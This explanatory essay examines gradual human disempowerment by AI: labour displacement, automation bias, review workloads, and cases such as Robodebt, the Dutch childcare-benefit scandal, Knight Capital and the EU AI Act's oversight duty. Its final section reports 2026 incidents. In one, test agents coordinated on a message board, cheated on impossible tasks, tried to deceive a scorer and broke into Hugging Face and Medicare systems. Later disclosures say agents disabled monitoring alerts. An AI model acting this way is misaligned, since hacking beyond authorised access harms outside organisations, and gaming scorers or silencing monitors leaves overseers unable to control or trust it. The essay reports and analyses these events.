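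Norway is the best evidence against a resource curse. It already had a stable democracy, honest officials and an active press when it discovered oil in 1969. It has remained democratic, and its wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) similarly found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that established democracies did not. A reader of Drago and Laine's essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, commented that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. That objection is valid against a comparison of two countries, but less so against the wider pattern that Masi and Ricciuti found.

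Even so, Norway has always depended on its citizens, unlike the imaginary country after automation. Oil supplies about 30% of its government's revenue, and the rest comes largely from an economy in which most adults work. Norwegians also staff the ministries and serve in the army. Their experience is good evidence that a healthy democracy can manage a large unearned income, but it provides little evidence about a democracy that no longer needs its citizens as workers, officials or soldiers.

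### Whether people will still have work to sell

Optimists think this situation will never arise. *The three main doctrines* quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun as saying that AI won't take people's jobs, and the investor Marc Andreessen as pointing out that tractors eliminated many farm jobs while new industries created others. Altman and Amodei, who run two of the largest AI companies, have suggested, however, that demand for human labour will disappear as AI advances. Kulveit and colleagues accept that new jobs replaced old ones in the past but think AI may break the pattern. Farm workers moved into jobs that tractors could not do, but an AI that could do nearly all mental work could also do most of the new jobs.

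Comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein used to explain why a superior AI might still hire people, offers some protection. Suppose an AI needs $200 of computing to do a bookkeeper's daily work, because chips are scarce and other businesses want them. A company will then hire a human bookkeeper for anything less than $200 a day. If chips become plentiful and the cost falls to $2, the bookkeeper may still find work, but for less than $2 a day. The principle implies that people will have work, but not that they can live on the pay. Wages could fall below the cost of food if AI companies were bidding for the land and energy used to produce it.

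Physical work may last longer. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI lowers the pay of office workers relative to manual workers until office workers start looking for manual jobs. In that case, the best policy in the model is to tax AI capital and subsidise manual labour and traditional capital, such as ordinary machinery. This could keep many people employed, but subsidised workers cost the government money, so it would still not depend on them for tax revenue.

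### Whether people can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push managers and ministers towards AI even if they dislike the result. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that does not. A government that keeps humans in its army and administration may fall behind a rival that replaces them with AI. People who expect AI to take over a kind of work also have less reason to train for it, which makes the replacement more likely.

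Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who writes that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also respond to what they believe is coming. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them may strike, vote for new parties or attack data centres long before it does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause.

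There are signs of the politics he describes. Argentina's government promised to add a responsible person to its automated companies after critics objected to leaving humans out. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, distinguishes between compensating people who lose work, retraining them, and restricting how employers use AI. It cites earlier research that found workers at risk of automation tend to favour compensation but do not necessarily want more spending on training. A government that followed their wishes might therefore choose the payments that Kulveit and colleagues fear will make people dependent.

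Jedlička's criticism weakens the claim that disempowerment will be smooth more than the claim that it could happen. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence voters and legislators. They also recommend mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but warn that each such rule reduces profits and so gives companies a reason to evade it. Jedlička offers no assurance that resistance would succeed. A social conflict over AI could end in sensible laws, or in a government that uses AI to suppress the protesters.

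Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that laws could enforce limits of this kind. He argues that AI systems which learn and act by themselves are moving outside the distinction between legal and illegal conduct, because the law judges persons, and these systems are not persons and do not respond to punishment. He thinks authoritarian states are as exposed as democracies. His argument doesn't show that the law would lose control, because courts can control a machine by controlling the people responsible for it. A better example, which he also gives, is AI agents that run on blockchains and manage their own money and computing. These raise the problem of agents without owners, which Leibo and colleagues hoped to solve by letting courts seize an agent's funds or software.

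Competition may displace workers faster in some industries than in others. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a formal model of firms that employ people and machines, describes both gradual and sudden displacement. If firms use a mix of the two, they gradually reduce the human share as AI improves. If some firms already use only machines and others only people, a small improvement in AI can drive out all the human-only firms at once. People who wanted to resist would have years to organise in the first case but might have very little warning in the second. The model also has conditions under which everyone remains employed.

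### How a loss in one place spreads

A common reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that the state can restrain companies and public opinion can restrain the state. They answer that influence can also run the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to shape legislation and public attitudes to smoking. In the imaginary country, companies that pay most of the taxes could demand lower rates or weaker labour laws, which would increase their profits and give them even more influence.

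Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Ideas have always needed people to believe them and pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful one in circulation without that limit. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers reported them, and companies trained later models on text that included those reports. A few lines of prompting can now produce a similar character in other companies' models. The example is small, and Sydney's spread owed much to people who found it entertaining.

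AI could also increase citizens' influence over institutions. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate. Direct democracy is impractical today because few people have time to study hundreds of bills, but an agent could read them all and represent its owner's views on each. Kulveit and colleagues also include AI delegates among their remedies. A capable AI adviser could also help a shopkeeper challenge a tax audit she would otherwise have to accept.

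These tools would help most while people still have power to use. If ten million delegates all ran on one company's model, that company would have a great opportunity to influence the country's votes. A citizen who never checked what her delegate supported would be in the same position as the harbour office that approved every plan unread. Kulveit and colleagues add that direct democracy could leave a state more exposed to manipulation of public opinion. An adviser that explains a citizen's rights is of limited use if the government can ignore those rights without consequences.

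### Adoption so far

Businesses are adopting AI quickly, but most of the economy does not yet resemble the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among those with at least 250 employees, 55% used it. Governments still get most of their money from people. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and AI companies paid only part of that.

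The adoption figures count any use of AI. A company that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets an AI agent choose its suppliers and dismiss its staff, though only the second has handed over much control. Job losses are also ambiguous evidence. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* mentions layoffs at Amazon, Meta and UPS that coincided with record spending on AI, but a company may dismiss workers to pay for data centres, or because it hired too many, without AI taking over their work.

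Present trends don't rule out a later collapse either. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simplified economic model in which wages rise early in automation, because people become more productive at the tasks they still do, and then collapse before AI can do everything. An industry divided between human and machine firms, as in *Organizing Intelligence*, could be just as misleading. Suppose human firms can make a product for $100 and machine firms for $150, and the machine firms' cost falls by 10% a year. After three years their cost is still $109, so they have few customers and a survey would find almost no displacement. A year later their cost is $98, and the human firms start to go out of business.

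Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would test their argument more directly, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital. None of these is easy to collect, because companies rarely record whether managers read decisions before approving them.

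## How control over critical systems is lost by delegation

Gradual disempowerment across a whole society would consist largely of cases like the harbour office, which kept its authority over the port but approved every plan without reading it. How a single organisation loses control, and whether a legal duty of human oversight can prevent this, therefore matters.

### From advice to dependence

Suppose a benefits office buys an AI system to assess claims. At first, an official reads each claim and forms a view before looking at the system's recommendation. To save time, the office starts filling in the recommendation on the form, so an official who disagrees has to change it and write a reason. Later, the system sends out each decision after an hour unless an official vetoes it. The number of claims grows until nobody looks at individual ones, and managers watch monthly totals and complaints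 instead. After a few years, the people who could assess a claim by hand have left, and the office can't run the scheme without the system's supplier.

| Stage | What people still do | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises | Decide each case themselves | Their independence, if they trust the system too much |
| Its advice becomes the default | Change the answer if they disagree | Their willingness to disagree, because it takes effort |
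| People have only a veto | Stop a decision before it takes effect | Their ability to step in, if the system acts too fast |
| Nobody reviews cases | Watch totals and complaints | Their knowledge of single cases, because there are too many |
| No fallback remains | Hold the legal right to take over | Their ability to use that right, because the skills have gone or belong to a supplier |

The office never decides to give up control, and each change may be sensible if the system makes fewer mistakes than the officials did. The process can also stop or reverse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions in response to a risk-scoring tool and then gradually returned to their earlier practices.

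### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead someone to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. The second kind of error contributed to the North American blackout of August 2003, in which about 50 million people lost power. Alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, and for more than an hour the control-room staff didn't realise they had stopped receiving alarms. Grid operators now use machine learning mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and there is little public evidence of AI running a grid by itself.

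Shaw and Nave, researchers at the Wharton School, tested how readily people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. In the first of their three experiments, 359 people answered seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately answer 10. One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others.

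People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could use the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer about four times in five. They were also more confident than the people who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

These figures also support an argument for delegation. If the chatbot is right on a share *a* of the puzzles, and people use it as they did in the experiment, their expected score in per cent is

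31.5 + 39.5*a*.

This is more than 45.8 whenever *a* is above about 0.36, so on average even a poor adviser made people more accurate. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) accepts that deferring to AI may be rational where it is more accurate than people. But people who defer to a machine repeat most of its mistakes, so they do not provide a second check on it.

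The participants had little reason to be careful, since nothing important depended on the puzzles. In the third experiment, half of them could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised how often people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. A benefits office would struggle to provide such immediate feedback, because it may not learn that a decision was wrong until someone appeals months later.

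Experts are less easily misled by wrong suggestions from AI, but the results vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when it was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The AI was simulated and gave 12 wrong suggestions in 40, so the experiment doesn't predict how often radiologists would err with a real product.

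In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall.

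Training may help too. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave a target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think military education is a likely reason but say they cannot prove it. A survey is also weak evidence of how people would act in combat.

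People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An oversight rule that simply encouraged people to overrule machines would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

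Small features of a job affect how often people correct a machine. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The benefits office therefore has a reason not to fill in the form in advance. Requiring the system to explain itself is a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

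### The arithmetic of review

Even a perfectly sceptical reviewer needs time to check a decision. Suppose the benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a day and has 20 reviewers who each work eight hours. If nobody takes a break, they have 57.6 seconds for each decision. That is enough time to check that a form is complete, but not to ring an employer about a disputed payslip.

| Decisions a day | Time for each, with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed to keep 57.6 seconds | Share that 20 reviewers could study for five minutes |
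|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57.6 seconds | 20 | 19.2% |
| 100,000 | 5.76 seconds | 200 | 1.92% |

If volume rises tenfold, reviewers have less than six seconds for each decision. The office could hire another 180 reviewers, but paying them might cancel out the savings it bought the system to achieve.

The 20 reviewers could instead examine a random sample properly. At five minutes per decision, they can check 1,920 a day. If 1% of 100,000 decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about 19 of the 1,000 errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate, but the other 981 or so claimants still receive a wrong decision. The system could flag the decisions with the lowest confidence scores for review, which would catch more errors if low scores reliably indicated likely mistakes. The reviewers would then never see the errors that had high confidence scores.

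A more accurate system makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect. Each of the 20 reviewers usually handles 500 decisions a day. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer sees an error about once every two days and approves everything else. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Total errors can still fall, but the office shouldn't count on its reviewers to catch those that remain.

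### Lost skills and outside suppliers

The last safeguard against losing control is the ability to do the work without the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. After AI became routine, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The fall is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which reports a trial using Norway's endoscopy registry, describes the evidence on whether AI erodes doctors' skills as scarce.

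An organisation can also have skilled staff and still depend on a supplier. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments, although they owned the computers and had the right to decide what ran on them. A benefits office that rents an AI model is even more exposed, because the supplier can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. A contract can guarantee notice and access to records, but the office would still lack the officials who used to assess claims.

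### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, the scheme assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, then has no work and honestly claims benefits in the second half. The scheme spreads her pay over 26 fortnights, as if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. She seems to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits, so the scheme sends her a debt notice.

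Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. The automated robodebt scheme issued about 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove it wrong. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

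Ministers never lost the power to stop Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. The New Daily reports evidence that officials ignored advice about its legality. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence that machines escape government control, but much stronger evidence that automation can spread one bad decision to hundreds of thousands of people and that a government can keep ignoring the warnings.

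### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority checked applications for childcare benefit with a risk model that had learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the authority automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review, who could label the applicant a fraudster. The official received no information about why the score was high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection authority later found discriminatory.

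The rules then turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. A parent who had received €12,000 and failed to pay a small part of her own contribution could have to repay the full €12,000. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, recounts how the government had rejected a clause allowing exceptions for hardship. The argument was, in effect, that the benefits office should "operate like a machine" because it handled so many payments. The office also received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum each year by reducing incorrect payments.

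The inquiry found that about 10,000 families were wrongly accused of fraud and forced to repay tens of thousands of euros, according to Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021). The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. By the middle of that year, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims.

Amnesty International accepts that the algorithm did not cause all of this harm. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency, and for years the courts upheld the harsh repayment rules. An accurate risk model would have spared some innocent parents from investigation, but under those rules a parent with one missing signature could still have lost the whole benefit.

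### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had almost no time to use its authority over its software. It had left an obsolete function in the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock market. On 1 August 2012, after the firm installed new code incorrectly, some orders triggered the old function, which could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

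Knight Capital's trading program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013). Checking each order for one second would have taken a person 139 eight-hour days. Knight lost more than $460 million, which brought it close to bankruptcy, and later paid a $12 million penalty.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that employees generally didn't review such emails when they arrived, because the emails weren't designed as alerts. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the servers where it worked properly, which made the losses worse. They could still change the program but did not understand what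 it was doing. An automatic limit would have been more useful than a faster human response. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it.

### What carries over to AI

None of these systems was advanced AI. Robodebt relied on simple averaging, and Knight's program was conventional trading software. The Dutch model learned from data but only scored applications. None pursued its own goals or exceeded its instructions, as some AI agents now do.

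The organisational failures could occur with any technology. An official who can't see the reasons for a risk score is in much the same position whether a small statistical model or a large language model produced it. Automatic limits, such as a bank's cap on what an AI agent can spend in an hour, also work even if nobody understands the software being limited.

A modern AI system might have avoided Robodebt's basic error, since it could read the student's payslips and notice that she had stopped working mid-year. But its own errors could be harder to find. Anyone with a calculator could show why averaging was wrong, and the same flaw explained hundreds of thousands of debts. A language model may make a different mistake in each case and still give a plausible explanation for each decision, so lawyers might have to challenge them one at a time.

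### Targets and nuclear weapons

Armies have strong reasons to delegate to AI, because a slow decision can cost their own soldiers' lives. The US military's Maven Smart System uses AI to help identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that an American unit using it with 20 people performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so each person was responsible for about 100 times as much of the result. That doesn't prove that anyone checks targets less carefully, since many of the 2,000 may have spent their time collecting and passing on information.

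The evidence about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped select suspected fighters in Gaza as targets, is disputed. Early reports claimed that officers had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. If so, commanders kept control, but each choice applied to many people at once. A commander who accepts 1,000 targets at 90% confidence should expect about 100 to be wrong, even if the system's confidence estimates are accurate.

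Governments have made their clearest promises of human control about the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over that decision. Their statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check either country's compliance. The next month, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

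The Lima statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president who is warned of incoming missiles might have about ten minutes to respond, and could keep sole authority to launch while relying entirely on a machine to determine what was happening. The United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment in 2022 that also covers actions critical to "informing" the decision.

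In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five, and ground radar had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Petrov could doubt the system because he had a second source of evidence and his own idea of what an attack would look like. An AI system that combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment might be more accurate, but it could also deprive an officer of the independent evidence needed to question it.

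### Europe's duty of human oversight

Governments that adopt AI often promise that a person will make the final decision, as Albania's did with Diella. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes a version of this promise law by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that assess benefit claims and those that serve as safety components in electricity supply, but the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

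Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The Act sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a decision in 5.76 seconds, but a court would have to decide what "effectively" means. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) adds that the Act doesn't resolve how to divide responsibility when a doctor and an AI system reach a diagnosis together.

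Critics fear that the overseer will mainly serve to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, but her job was to monitor a machine that rarely required intervention, and people are bad at staying attentive in that kind of work.

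*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a test for whether an overseer is merely nominal, which requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. The Dutch officials who received unexplained risk scores would fail this test, although they had the power to decide. A reviewer who had the authority to reject any claim but less than six seconds to read it would also fail.

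This is an objection to token oversight, and a well-equipped reviewer can still give a claimant a real chance of correcting a mistake. Organisations can also measure whether their reviewers catch errors. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. A benefits office could add claims with known errors to the queue and have staff assess claims without the system one day a month. Article 14 does not expressly require either exercise.

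## When AI agents exceed the authority they were given

Robodebt and Knight Capital's trading program did work people had assigned to them, though they did it badly. In 2026, several AI agents did things nobody had asked for or permitted, including breaking into other organisations' computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

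In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It says that the instructions told each agent to use only the intended weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

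OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block risky hacking in its public products because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, according to its first disclosure on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not cover this test.

Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents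 got the flags, so the attack could not have improved their results.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

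Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity three days later and connected it to the intrusion on 20 July. The software developer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

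Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing. The managers who handled the crash did not know about the message board, and agents soon created another.

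### Medicare and the other incidents

The Australian incident began in June 2026, when OpenAI asked an agent in an internal training and evaluation environment to investigate public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Then, on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

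The known harm was small. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes an email in which OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or credentials, deleted data or "established ongoing access". Dinheiro Vivo, however, reports that the agent did look at credentials. OpenAI's agents also accessed data on other Australian government websites, at least five in all.

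OpenAI did not report the agent's breach to the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company sent its report to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later.

Some of Anthropic's agents also hacked other organisations' websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

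The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, multi-step hacking operations, as OpenAI noted in its July disclosure. This finding about the models' abilities does not show how often they would attack a target that nobody had assigned.

### Early signs of lost control, or badly run tests

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". On this reading, the agents showed that they could work around technical controls, cooperate without permission and do damage that no human had directed.

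The incident only partly fits the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The agents operated outside anyone's control for several days, but people regained control by cancelling credentials and stopping the test runs.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames OpenAI. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and calling the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI's own findings give this view some support. It found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it repeated the test with the instructions and software used in public ChatGPT. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents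 breached Hugging Face.

A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If there had been seven attackers instead of 700, one of them could still have found a way in and told the others. In July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the message board. The next day, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others joined in.

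There is little evidence that the agents sought lasting independence. Some agreed to end their own runs early, even though they would probably fail their tasks, to give the others information about the scorer. A system trying to preserve itself would be unlikely to do that. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to deceive the automated scorer but only rare, weak signs of intent to deceive people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

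Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

Faulty test conditions also don't explain why the agents continued after recognising that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 active on the board during the main attack joined it. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure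 of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) as of security.

These findings are relevant to the experts' disagreement about how likely a severe loss of control is. In February, Bengio and colleagues saw no immediate risk. The agents' break-in to well-defended computers weakens the sceptics' argument that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities. However, controlling a company's servers for two days is very far from escaping human control for good. The incident did not test the sceptics' other argument, that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, because nobody had switched the monitoring on.

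More recent evidence is less reassuring. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two disclosures that Bonta cites in his lawsuit. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Neither disclosure shows how likely a catastrophe is, but they weaken the argument that the July attack happened only because the monitors were off, since an agent that can disable a monitor may also misbehave when one is running.

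In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect agents to be easiest to control when one organisation governs them all, harder in shared systems with agreed rules, and hardest in open environments with no central authority. Yet the Hugging Face attack began in the first setting, with OpenAI running every agent involved.

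### Who answered for the agents

None of the agents had any legal status, but governments still found people to question. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney and apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend. Kwon admitted that the company should have told the government about the breaches much sooner. Australia was considering a law requiring companies to report such breaches, and Kwon said OpenAI would support it.

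The hearing seems to have affected how OpenAI behaves, or at least what it promises. Kwon said the company would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had just alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government websites.

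California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties whom the state may name later. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

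Bonta refers to "80 known incidents", a figure that comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing. They are not 80 confirmed attacks. The complaint seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a court counted each incident as one violation, the two named defendants would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

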